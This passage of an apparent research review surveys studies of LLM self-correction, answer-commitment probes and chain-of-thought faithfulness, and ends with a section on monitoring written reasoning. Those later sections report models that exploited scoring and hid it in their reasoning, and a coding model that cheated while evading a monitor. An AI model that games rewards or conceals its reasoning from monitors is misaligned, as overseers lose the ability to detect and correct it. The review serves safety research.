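Both models repaired 35% of their wrong answers. The larger model was far less likely to spoil a right answer, yet it lost accuracy overall because it had so many more right answers to spoil. If $a$ is the accuracy before review, $r$ the share of wrong answers repaired and $h$ the share of right answers lost, then

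$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

This is one step of Miranda's two-state model, with $h$ as the error rate. Review helps only if the initial accuracy is below $r/(r+h)$. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked its work by writing and answering questions. It corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers ($r$) and changed 7.5% of its right ones to wrong ones ($h$). At those rates, review would help if the model's initial accuracy on a test were below about 84% and hurt if it were higher.

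On *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, five non-reasoning models reviewed their own answers and made 342 worse and 233 better. The loss was 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, where the models had fewer right answers to lose. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the models had repeated it 56.1% of the time.

The 8-billion-parameter model's gain in Zhang's study may also come partly from its weak start. Its first answers were right only 17.4% of the time, which is very low for this model on school arithmetic, so the comparison may not meet Kamoi's requirement that self-correction start from the best possible answer. Zhang also tried five review prompts on the reading questions, using 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, and more forceful requests to change the answer changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

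Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, obtained better results with newer models, particularly on problems whose answers are easy to check. In one task, a model had to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula came out true. Such a combination can be hard to find but is easy to check. Reviewing its own answers raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without making any right answers wrong, and raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%.

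On difficult reasoning problems without multiple-choice options, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 80.9% to 82.3% after it reviewed its answers. It corrected wrong answers on 1.8% of the problems and changed right answers to wrong ones on 0.4%, so reviewing its answers does not necessarily make a strong model less accurate.

After reviewing its answers, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 34.2% to 35.4% accuracy on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. This gain was not statistically significant. The model changed 10.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so it lost more than a quarter of the answers it had initially gotten right.

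Stav and colleagues did not compare review with a majority vote among separate attempts, which outperformed debate in Huang's tests. Their gains show that review can help current kinds of models on suitable tasks, but not that it is the best use of the extra computation.

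## When the answer is fixed inside the model

A model that reviews its finished answer may have settled on that answer long before writing it down. If so, most of the reasoning in between had little chance of correcting a mistake. Researchers make the model answer early or examine its internal states to try to find when the answer becomes fixed.

### Forced answers and probes

Researchers can force an answer at many points in the same trace to see how the model's answer would change as it reasons. At each point, they cut the trace and add the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". They then record what the model writes next and the probability it assigned to that text.

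The added phrase itself pushes the model to choose, so the model might not have kept to a forced answer. A correct forced answer also doesn't show whether the visible reasoning produced it. *Drop the Act* (2026), which uses forced answers to find text written after an answer is available, acknowledges this limit.

Researchers can use a probe without cutting the trace. They record the model's internal states during many traces, label each state with the answer the model eventually gave, and train the probe to predict the label from the state. If the probe can predict the answers on new traces, the states contain information that predicts the answer. The model may not be using that information, so some researchers also alter the states and check whether the answer changes.

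A probe can also succeed because the model is about to write an answer's name, whether or not it will choose that answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles with several candidate answers. They trained two probes of the same design on the states just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate. One identified the candidate the model was about to mention 96.6% of the time. The other identified the model's final answer only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance. The final answer became easy to read only just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before that point and 85.7% one token before.

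The pattern reversed when Qwen3-8B reasoned about questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the type of probe at the same time, so they can't say which one caused the reversal.

A probe may also detect an answer before the model would give it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that the answer favoured by the model's own output usually became correct and stayed correct only near the end of the trace.

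### Answers readable before any reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) looked for the final answer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It used five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions but not to write long chains of thought. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a statement about sports was plausible or whether a conclusion followed from some premises.

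The probe was simple. For 500 training questions, the researchers averaged the internal states that preceded a "yes" and those that preceded a "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

They then scored new questions by how closely the direction of the model's state matched that of $w$. The AUC of these scores is the chance that a question the model later answers "yes" scores higher than one it later answers "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

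The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The table gives its range across the five models and the average effect of reasoning on accuracy. The last two columns show how often replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis, or with a version containing a misleading mistake, changed a correct answer.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Changed by removing reasoning | Changed by wrong reasoning |
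|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1.2 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging sports statements | 0.81–0.96 | 9.4 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 9.7 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Cox and colleagues argue that answers are harder to predict in advance when the model needs its reasoning to work them out. The table only partly supports this. Reasoning helped about as much with sports statements as with logic, but the sports answers were easier to predict. On logic, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning but also had the highest AUC.

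The anachronism results show that a probe can predict an answer that is not yet fixed. The probes predicted these answers almost perfectly before any reasoning, yet misleading reasoning overturned more than half of them in every model. The probes may be detecting a property of the question, such as whether it describes something impossible, from which the answer usually follows. Cox and colleagues think this is more likely than the probes detecting a feature that encodes the answer directly.

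To test whether the direction $w$ affects the answer, they added a multiple of it to the model's states at every token after the prompt, a technique called steering. For comparison, they pushed the states equally far in random directions at right angles to $w$. In every combination, steering along $w$ changed the answer more often than steering in the random directions.

When steering produced a wrong answer, the reasoning sometimes changed to support it. A model steered towards "yes" on a question about the footballer Lionel Messi wrote that he was a basketball player. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion did not follow from it. One model worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then accepted the statement that the sports car was the newest.

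Each kind of failure has another possible explanation. Where the conclusion didn't follow from the reasoning, steering could have changed the conclusion directly and left the reasoning sound, because it also acted on the answer's tokens, as Cox and colleagues point out. Where the model invented a premise, steering may have altered the reasoning, which then led to the wrong answer in the usual way. Many of the traces were also incoherent. In a random sample of 200, a language model judged that 47 had only a false premise, 40 had only a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 had both. The share with both rose with stronger steering.

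This kind of mismatch may occur without steering. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a preliminary study of an open model, describes written reasoning that is often sound but does not change the model's earlier commitment.

The results were much weaker in GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested. Its AUC was much lower than the other models' on every task except anachronisms. Even on anachronisms, where its AUC was above 0.9, steering along $w$ changed barely more answers than a random push did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in their written reasoning, though the steering method may also be poorly suited to them.

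### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer through the reasoning traces of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared MMLU questions, which mostly require recalling facts, with GPQA-Diamond's graduate-level science questions, which usually take several steps of reasoning. Both tests are multiple choice with four options.

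Boppana and colleagues tried to predict the model's final answer at each point in a trace in three ways: with a probe, a forced answer, and a monitor. The monitor was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the trace so far and named the option the trace seemed to favour, or said that it couldn't tell. If the probe and the forced answer succeed much earlier than the monitor, the model has an answer that is not yet evident from its text. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

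Their probe, which combined information from many tokens, predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers on MMLU with 88.0% accuracy, compared with 31.9% for a probe that used one token at a time. This gap suggests caution about the puzzle results of Han and colleagues, whose probe used the state at a single token and could have missed information spread across the trace.

On MMLU, probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor took much longer to catch up. On GPQA, all three started much lower and improved more gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the monitor's accuracy changed faster over the trace than the probe's by 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA, so on the harder GPQA questions the text and the internal signal developed together. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

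The researchers trained their probes on MMLU and applied them to GPQA, which could have made GPQA answers look less readable. But forced answers need no training and showed the same contrast. A bigger concern is that the monitor had instructions to say it couldn't tell the answer while the text was still going through the options. A trace that considers all four options before choosing will therefore look performative if the first guess is also the final answer, even if considering another option could have changed the answer.

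Difficulty also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues ran the MMLU test on smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The probe predicted the answer better at the start in the larger models, with similar results for those with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

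### Backtracking and changes of belief

If a model backtracks while its internal answer never changes, the backtracking is probably for show. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU responses, Boppana and colleagues found that the probe gave the final answer at least 90% probability throughout. These responses contained 0.020 instances of backtracking, sudden realisation or reconsideration per step, compared with 0.045 in the other responses. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, with 0.053 compared with 0.096.

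According to the paper's abstract, such changes occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The figures support a weaker conclusion, since confident responses still had about half as many changes per step as the comparison group. That group also included every response that fell short of the 90% standard, even if its predicted answer never shifted much. Models change course more often when they are less certain, but some of their apparent reconsideration happens when the probe indicates high confidence.

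The researchers also checked whether the models changed course within ten steps of a shift in the probe's prediction, defined as a change of at least 20 percentage points between consecutive steps. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often after such a shift as in stretches without one, but on GPQA it did not. The results for GPT-OSS were different, and changing the window or the minimum shift altered the pattern substantially.

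Individual traces can be clearer. In one, DeepSeek-R1 visibly recovered from an early wrong commitment. Asked what a print command would output in Python 3, it at first favoured the answer that would be correct in Python 2. After it had gone through the options, the probe gave that wrong answer about 90% probability. At step 38, the model brought up the difference between the two versions and corrected its answer, and the probe's prediction changed at around the same time.

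### The commitment boundary

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used forced answers to locate a turning point in each reasoning trace. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond.

They cut each trace after every sentence and forced an answer each time. If the trace has $n$ sentences, this gives $n+1$ answers, including one with no reasoning at all. Let $p_i$ be the model's confidence after sentence $i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

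$$\Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}, \qquad i^* = \underset{1 \le i \le n}{\arg\max}\; \Delta_i$$

The paper's main text describes $p_i$ as the model's confidence in its current top answer, whereas an appendix describes it as the probability of the first token of the final answer. Under the first definition, the largest rise in $p_i$ could in principle occur when the model reaches a wrong answer that it later replaces.

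The researchers also gave each sentence one of three labels, using a threshold halfway between the model's confidence with no reasoning and its confidence after the full trace (0.6 if these were 0.2 and 1.0, for example). A sentence is labeled "no guess" if confidence at that point is below the threshold. If confidence is above it, the label is "final guess" when the forced answer matches the answer the model eventually gives, and "interim guess" when it doesn't.

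Confidence usually rose abruptly. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in gemma-4-26B, depending on the problem set, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. After that point, confidence stayed above the threshold in every analysed trace. Words such as "wait" and "but" began sentences about as often after the boundary as before it, so they were poor signs that the answer was still undecided.

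Scalena and colleagues then corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems, changing each selected number by up to 5. In one test, they kept only the text up to the boundary, corrupted it and forced the model to answer. In the other, they kept the whole trace and corrupted only the text after the boundary. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

| Numbers corrupted | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
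|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The researchers conclude that the reasoning after the boundary has little or no effect on the answer. But the comparison is biased toward that conclusion, because the model had only damaged reasoning to work from in the first test and still had an intact route to the answer in the second. The later text also had some effect, since corrupting half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers. Some of those changes may have come from altering a written statement of the answer, the effect that Garcia found in finished solutions. The model could not continue reasoning in either test, so the 61% figure is not a recovery rate.

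### Confident answers that the model later revises

Whether an answer counts as final depends on what happens later in the trace. Suppose a model solving the baker's problem writes 36 instead of 33, and its forced answer is already a confident 12. The table shows the labels for the same sentences in two versions of the trace, one that ends with 12 and one that later corrects the mistake.

| Latest text | Confident forced answer | If the trace ends with 12 | If the trace ends with 11 |
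|---|---|---|---|
| 48 rolls | None | No guess | No guess |
| 36 rolls left | 12 | Final guess, boundary | Interim guess |
| 12 bags | 12 | Final guess | Interim guess |
| Wait, 33 rolls, so 11 bags | 11 | Not written | Final guess, boundary |

After "36 rolls left", the text and the model's internal states are identical in both versions. The model counts as committed to 12 in the first version and as just considering it in the second, only because of what it writes afterwards. If a model overturns a confident answer, the method classifies that answer as an interim guess and places the boundary later. The study therefore can't show that models never revise confident answers.

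Its counts suggest that they often do. Of 4,366 traces by gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the easier mathematics set, 41% contained at least one interim guess above the confidence threshold. On GPQA, 65% of 626 traces did. MATH-500 traces with interim guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those without.

Some interim guesses in mathematics may be partial results, like the 48 a model might give if interrupted after the baker's first step. This could help explain why separate attempts at the same problem tended to produce the same interim guesses at similar points. On GPQA, the answer is one of four letters, so an interim guess can't be a partial result.

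The way the researchers selected traces probably raised these percentages. They excluded traces where the model was right without reasoning, and kept only those where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. Nearly every remaining trace must therefore have moved to the correct answer from a wrong or uncertain start. The selection also removed traces in which the model settled on a wrong answer and kept it, so the study shows how correct answers become fixed but provides very little evidence about how wrong ones do.

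*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The researchers scored every option at the start of the reasoning and after each quarter of it. In 33.8% of the model's multiple-choice errors, the final wrong option was ahead by the midpoint and stayed ahead. In the rest, it took a lasting lead only later. These figures cover only errors, so they don't measure how often a model recovers when a wrong option is ahead at the midpoint. Measuring that would require following every such trace, including those that ended correctly.

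Scalena and colleagues trained probes to distinguish interim from final guesses while the model was still writing, which partly addresses the problem of hindsight. In gpt-oss-20b, the probe detected the boundary at or shortly after the right place in 92% of MATH-500 traces and fired too early in 6%, compared with 3% to 20% on the other problem sets. The model's internal states therefore seem to carry some information about whether an answer will last, though the probe might be relying on simple cues, such as signs that a calculation is complete. When the researchers used the probe to stop gpt-oss-20b's reasoning early, its mistakes lowered accuracy on the logic puzzles from 97% to 86%.

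### Comparing the text and the internal answer at every step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured how often a model's internal commitment to an answer arrived at the same time as its written answer. They tested nine open models with up to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of reasoning problems. They mainly used the logit lens, which applies the last stage of a model's computation to its earlier internal states to see which tokens those states would make most likely.

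Li and colleagues counted a model as internally committed if the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3. They counted the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer appeared anywhere in it. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Of the 168,302 mismatches they classified, 58.0% were steps where the answer's internal probability barely changed. They interpret these steps as reasoning that continues after the model has settled on its answer.

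The main weakness for research on recovery is that the measure tracks only the correct answer, so a model that is certain of a wrong answer looks uncommitted. The text measure is also crude, because a trace can mention the correct answer while listing possibilities or even rejecting it.

Li and colleagues describe another problem with an example from Qwen2.5-14B. The model proved that an expression was at least 16, then wrote that its minimum value was therefore 16. The internal probability of the answer was zero after the proof and rose to one only when the model stated the conclusion. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may capture the model's commitment to the answer's token but miss its knowledge of the solution. Han and colleagues found a similar problem with probes.

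Li and colleagues tested whether the apparently redundant steps mattered by cutting traces at one of them and forcing the model to answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step. But in each trace they had chosen the redundant step where the correct answer was most probable, so high accuracy there is not surprising. The advantage over a cut one or two steps away was only 2.8 points. It also varied by task, from 8.0 points on logical deduction problems to about zero on MATH-500 and GPQA, so even by this measure, models do not seem to finish early on every kind of problem.

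### Why arithmetic answers appear later

Garcia found that models writing out school arithmetic had settled early on fewer than 5% of their answers. Differences between tasks may explain why a probe can predict other answers before the first word of reasoning. A model can often judge whether a statement about sports is plausible without writing anything. The baker's problem takes several dependent calculations, and a model may have to write some of them down.

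The answer format also affects how often an early guess matches the final answer. A random guess has a 50% chance of matching on a yes-or-no question and a 25% chance on a question with four options, but it will almost never match when the answer is a number. Models will therefore seem to settle on answers early more often on multiple-choice tests than on numerical ones, even if they are equally uncertain on both.

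An early boundary also does not mean the model skipped the calculation. Kang and colleagues found that reasoning models often write at length after first reaching an answer. If a model solves the problem in the first fifth of its trace and spends the rest checking, the boundary will come about 20% of the way through, even though the model needed every step before it. Garcia's figure, however, came from ordinary written solutions, which usually stop once they reach the answer.

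One result seems to contradict this explanation. Li and colleagues found that the text and the internal answer tended to match less where reasoning improved accuracy more, with a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and task. But this correlation depended on one benchmark, ProsQA, in which models must find a path through a network of statements. Without ProsQA, the correlation was 0.09 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

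Scalena and colleagues also report that the boundary's position depended more on the model than on task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty had a large effect. The selection of traces could explain much of this disagreement. Scalena and colleagues removed the questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, which are the ones whose answers are most likely to be fixed from the start.

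## Whether the written reasoning records the recovery

Most people who read a chain of thought have only the text, with no probe or forced answer to check it against. The text can mislead them about recovery because a model may correct an error without writing the correction down, or write a correction that has no effect on its answer.

### Corrections missing from the text

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, planted errors in the reasoning traces of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all now old models, and sorted the recoveries by hand. For each model, they took 300 problems it had solved correctly from each of four sets of arithmetic word problems. They changed a number in each trace and had the model continue from that point. They discarded any change that would not have led to a wrong answer, so a right answer meant that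 the model had recovered.

Three students labelled the recoveries. They called a recovery "faithful" if the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation, or wrote the correct value straight after the wrong one, and "unfaithful" if a reader could not tell from the text how the model got from the wrong value to the right answer. The table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, as percentages of all continuations.

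| Model | Error | Recovered | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Number raised by 1 | 79.0 | 50.7 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4 | Number raised by 101 | 97.8 | 81.1 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Number raised by 1 | 67.7 | 2.7 | 65.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Number raised by 101 | 89.7 | 1.8 | 87.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | Number raised by 1 | 31.7 | 2.6 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | Number raised by 101 | 79.3 | 7.0 | 72.3 |

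Claude 3 Opus recovered from about two-thirds of the small errors, but its written reasoning showed the correction in only about 4% of those recoveries. The last column probably understates silent recovery, because a recovery counted as faithful even if the model wrote the right value after the wrong one without comment.

Yee and colleagues also tested how GPT-4 alone responded when they varied how often the wrong value appeared. On GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered from 79% of calculation errors when the wrong value appeared once and from 26% when the text had already repeated it. This supports the idea that an error gets harder to repair once later steps have used it, although the two sets of altered traces were not identical. When the value was repeated, faithful recovery fell on all four sets of problems, while unfaithful recovery rose on two.

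Changes to the text affected faithful recovery, where the model mentions its correction, differently from unfaithful recovery, where it doesn't. Yee and colleagues conclude that the two have distinct mechanisms. But a model might have one way of correcting errors and a separate tendency to mention the correction. When the researchers asked Claude 3 Opus to "notice and fix any mistakes", faithful recovery on GSM8K rose from 3% to 16%, while total recovery rose only from 70% to 77%, so the instruction may mostly have changed what Claude reported.

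Silent corrections are harder to study in unaltered traces. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for them in five models that had not been trained to write long chains of thought. Each model answered thousands of mathematics and physics questions in numbered steps. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then searched the correct answers for mistakes that the first model had fixed in a later step without acknowledging them. In one trace, the model concluded that a woman had to leave home 9 minutes before someone else arrived at a theatre. In the next step, it changed the figure to 21 minutes without acknowledging the error.

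Silent corrections appeared in at most 0.12% of correct answers on GSM8K, 0.44% to 2.07% on harder mathematics problems, and 0.22% to 2.14% on the mathematics and physics parts of MMLU. These rates are not comparable with those of Yee and colleagues, who divided by the number of planted errors. For example, if 30 of 1,000 correct answers each contain a serious mistake and the model silently corrects 20 of those mistakes, the rate is 2% of correct answers but two-thirds of mistakes.

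Arcuschin and colleagues treat the search as a negative result because the models had probably seen many of the problems in training. A model that has memorized an answer can give it regardless of what its steps contain. Memorization is a less likely explanation for the silent recoveries that Phan and colleagues found, since these persisted on newly written problems.

### Written corrections that change nothing

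It seems common for reasoning models to write as if they are correcting themselves when they aren't. Kang and colleagues found that most reflections didn't change the answer, and measurements by Boppana, Scalena and their colleagues suggest that models often write "wait" after they have settled on an answer.

A check that leaves the answer unchanged may still be able to catch errors. In the baker's problem, a model might reach 33 rolls, redo the subtraction, and get 33 again. Counting changed answers can't show whether that check would have caught an error or would have confirmed any number. Experimenters could test this by changing the 33 to 36 just before the check and seeing whether the model corrects it.

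Sometimes the written work clearly fails to determine the answer, as when DeepSeek-R1 contradicted its own multiplication in the tests by Cui and colleagues.

### Cutting and corrupting a trace

Many of these experiments build on *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a 175-billion-parameter model used its reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning traces averaged only four sentences.

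"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" cut each reasoning trace after every sentence and asked the model for an answer. In a separate test, it replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue before answering. The paper treats an unchanged answer as a sign that the reasoning was post hoc, meaning that the model wrote it after the conclusion was settled. It also reworded the start of the trace to check whether the phrasing carried hidden information, and replaced the whole trace with dots to check whether the model just benefited from having more tokens to compute with.

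Cutting the trace short changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Rewording the trace made little difference, and replacing it with dots did not improve accuracy. The model's dependence on its trace was a poor predictor of how much the trace helped. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but damaging the reasoning changed the answers more often than on any other set except algebra.

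Later researchers kept these interventions but changed how they scored and interpreted them. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapts the tests to score individual traces instead of whole sets of questions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the trace with a single ellipsis, because repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. It applies this test to traces that another method had labelled unfaithful because they didn't mention a hint in the question. If removing such a trace changes the answer, the trace influenced the answer even though it omitted the hint. Garcia's controls separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of a stated answer.

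### Why a robust model can look unfaithful

Lanham's mistake test plants an error in the model's reasoning and lets the model continue from there, so the model can correct the error. If it does, its answer stays the same, and the test counts the unchanged answer as evidence of post hoc reasoning, even when the model has written a correction such as "Wait, that should be 33".

Suppose an experimenter takes traces that led to the right answer, plants an error in each one, and has two models continue 100 traces each.

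| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the error forward to a wrong answer | 10 | 80 |
| Corrects the error in the text and answers correctly | 80 | 0 |
| Answers correctly without a written correction | 10 | 20 |
| **Robustness: answers that are right** | 90% | 20% |
| **Dependence on the trace: answers that changed** | 10% | 80% |
| **Traces whose text leads to the answer** | 90% | 80% |

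When every original answer is right, robustness and dependence add up to 100%, so raising one lowers the other. Reading the traces gives a different ranking, because A usually writes down its corrections. Much of the apparent conflict between accuracy and faithfulness in this example therefore comes from the scoring.

Silent recovery can make a model more useful to people who want only the answer but less useful to people who need to follow the reasoning. If Model A learned to correct its remaining 10 errors without mentioning them, its robustness would rise to 100%, but the share of its traces whose text leads to the answer would fall to 80%.

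Lanham found that larger models were less faithful on most tasks. This may be because they are better at catching planted errors or can answer more of the questions without any reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) retests the relationship between size and faithfulness with similar concerns in mind. The reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues found to be highly robust would also score as almost entirely unfaithful on the mistake test, although they often expressed doubt after their reasoning was altered.

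### Three uses of a trace

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants from the trace. Someone checking whether an argument is valid needs only the text. If every step holds, the conclusion follows, even if the model guessed the answer and built the argument afterwards. A trace that gives 36 rolls and then divides 33 by 3 reaches the right number of bags, but it is not a valid proof.

Arcuschin and colleagues found similar gaps on problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. In one correct answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example, claimed a "careful examination of the constraints", and concluded that an equation had no solutions in infinitely many cases. When asked about that step in a separate conversation, the model identified it as invalid. The researchers conclude that traces are more useful for discounting bad answers than for certifying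 good ones. This is sensible advice for readers who can't check every step, but a complete proof does establish its conclusion if someone has checked it.

Explaining why a model gave an answer is much harder, since the trace must reflect what determined the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues tested this with 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one place is south of another and the same question with the places swapped. Asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. Asked the reverse, it wrongly answered no again, on the grounds that "south of" had no practical meaning for places so far apart. Neither trace mentioned that the order of the places might have influenced the answer.

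The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy was at least 50 percentage points lower on one than on the other and the errors matched a general leaning towards "yes" or "no". The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but the test detects only one kind of hidden influence. Arcuschin and colleagues also acknowledge that swapping the places might change which facts a model recalls, and that these facts might determine the answer. In the typical model with enough cases to analyse, the argument changed without such a change in the facts in 18% of unfaithful pairs.

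Researchers nevertheless often treat reasoning traces as explanations. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret models. The evidence for using traces to find faulty arguments is much stronger than the evidence for treating them as accurate explanations.

A monitor watching for bad intent needs only enough information to notice that something is wrong, not a full explanation. For example, a trace can leave out a subtraction and still reveal a plan to cheat on a test.

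### Reasons to trust monitoring

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning might work. On hard tasks, models have to write down some of their reasoning, because a long sequence of dependent operations must pass through the text. They also tend to write reasoning down when they don't need to. The researchers trust the first reason more, because training or a model's awareness that it is being monitored could weaken that tendency. Even on a hard task, though, a model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning.

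METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested the role of difficulty. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B mathematics problems that the models had failed in ten out of ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others required calculation. The answers were whole numbers that a model was unlikely to guess, so a correct answer showed that the model had used the clue. METR then checked whether the trace acknowledged the clue or showed the main steps of working it out.

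In 21,272 traces where the model could not use the clue without written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly did neither. A separate monitor, which was not told whether there had been a clue, identified 99.3% of the traces that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. It still detected about 99% when the clue was simple enough for the model to use without written reasoning.

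These results help explain why a monitor may still work even when models often correct errors silently. A model can often redo a subtraction like the baker's without writing it down, but would probably need written steps to plan a long deception. However, METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and using a clue is only a stand-in for harmful behaviour. A model with a reason to hide what it was doing might write differently.

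nostalgebraist's *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) adds that the alternatives are imperfect too. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, the essay argues that other methods of explaining models also have trouble with faithfulness and reveal less than a chain of thought does.

### Reasons for doubt

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should focus on changes in a model's internal states. Wang compares this view with two others. One is that the written steps do the reasoning, in which case changing their content should affect answers more than changing internal states does. The other is that models benefit mainly from extra computation, whatever form it takes, in which case meaningless tokens should often work as well.

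Wang cites evidence that a model's internal states can be used to predict whether its answer will be correct before the text shows it, and that altering a few internal features can improve reasoning without any written steps. But most of these studies did not hold the amount of computation constant, and a probe can predict an answer before the model has committed to it. Wang accepts both limits and calls the view that reasoning happens internally a default hypothesis. Wang also agrees that written steps matter more when a task forces the model to use them, so this view is compatible with monitoring written reasoning on hard tasks.

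Evidence from models that learned to cheat is more worrying for monitoring. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers trained models on tasks whose scoring they could exploit. The models learned the exploits but, on most tasks, almost never mentioned them in their reasoning. Some exploits may have been simple enough to use without written reasoning, in which case Korbak's argument about hard tasks would not cover them.

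Training can also make traces less informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces. A language model rated how completely and clearly the traces showed the reasoning, and the average score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Further training recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

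That further training samples $n$ traces for the same question, each with its own output. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives to output $i$ after trace $k$. The training rewards trace $i$ for making its own output more probable than the group of traces does on average:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{\bar p_i}$$

Here $\bar p_i$ is the average of $p_{i1},\dots,p_{in}$, and $L_i$ is the length of output $i$. If a model would answer "11 bags" with the same probability after every trace, including one that ended with 12, the reward is zero because the traces carry no information about the answer. The method also limits how much the outputs after a given trace can change, which discourages the model from developing a private code.

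Anwar and colleagues then tried the method on a small coding model that had learned to cheat while hiding it from a monitor. The monitor's detection rate rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Training the model to write longer traces instead gave a detection rate of only 3.9%, so length explains little of the gain. Some of the hidden information can therefore be recovered, but the monitor still missed most of the cheating.

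### What developers and users can see

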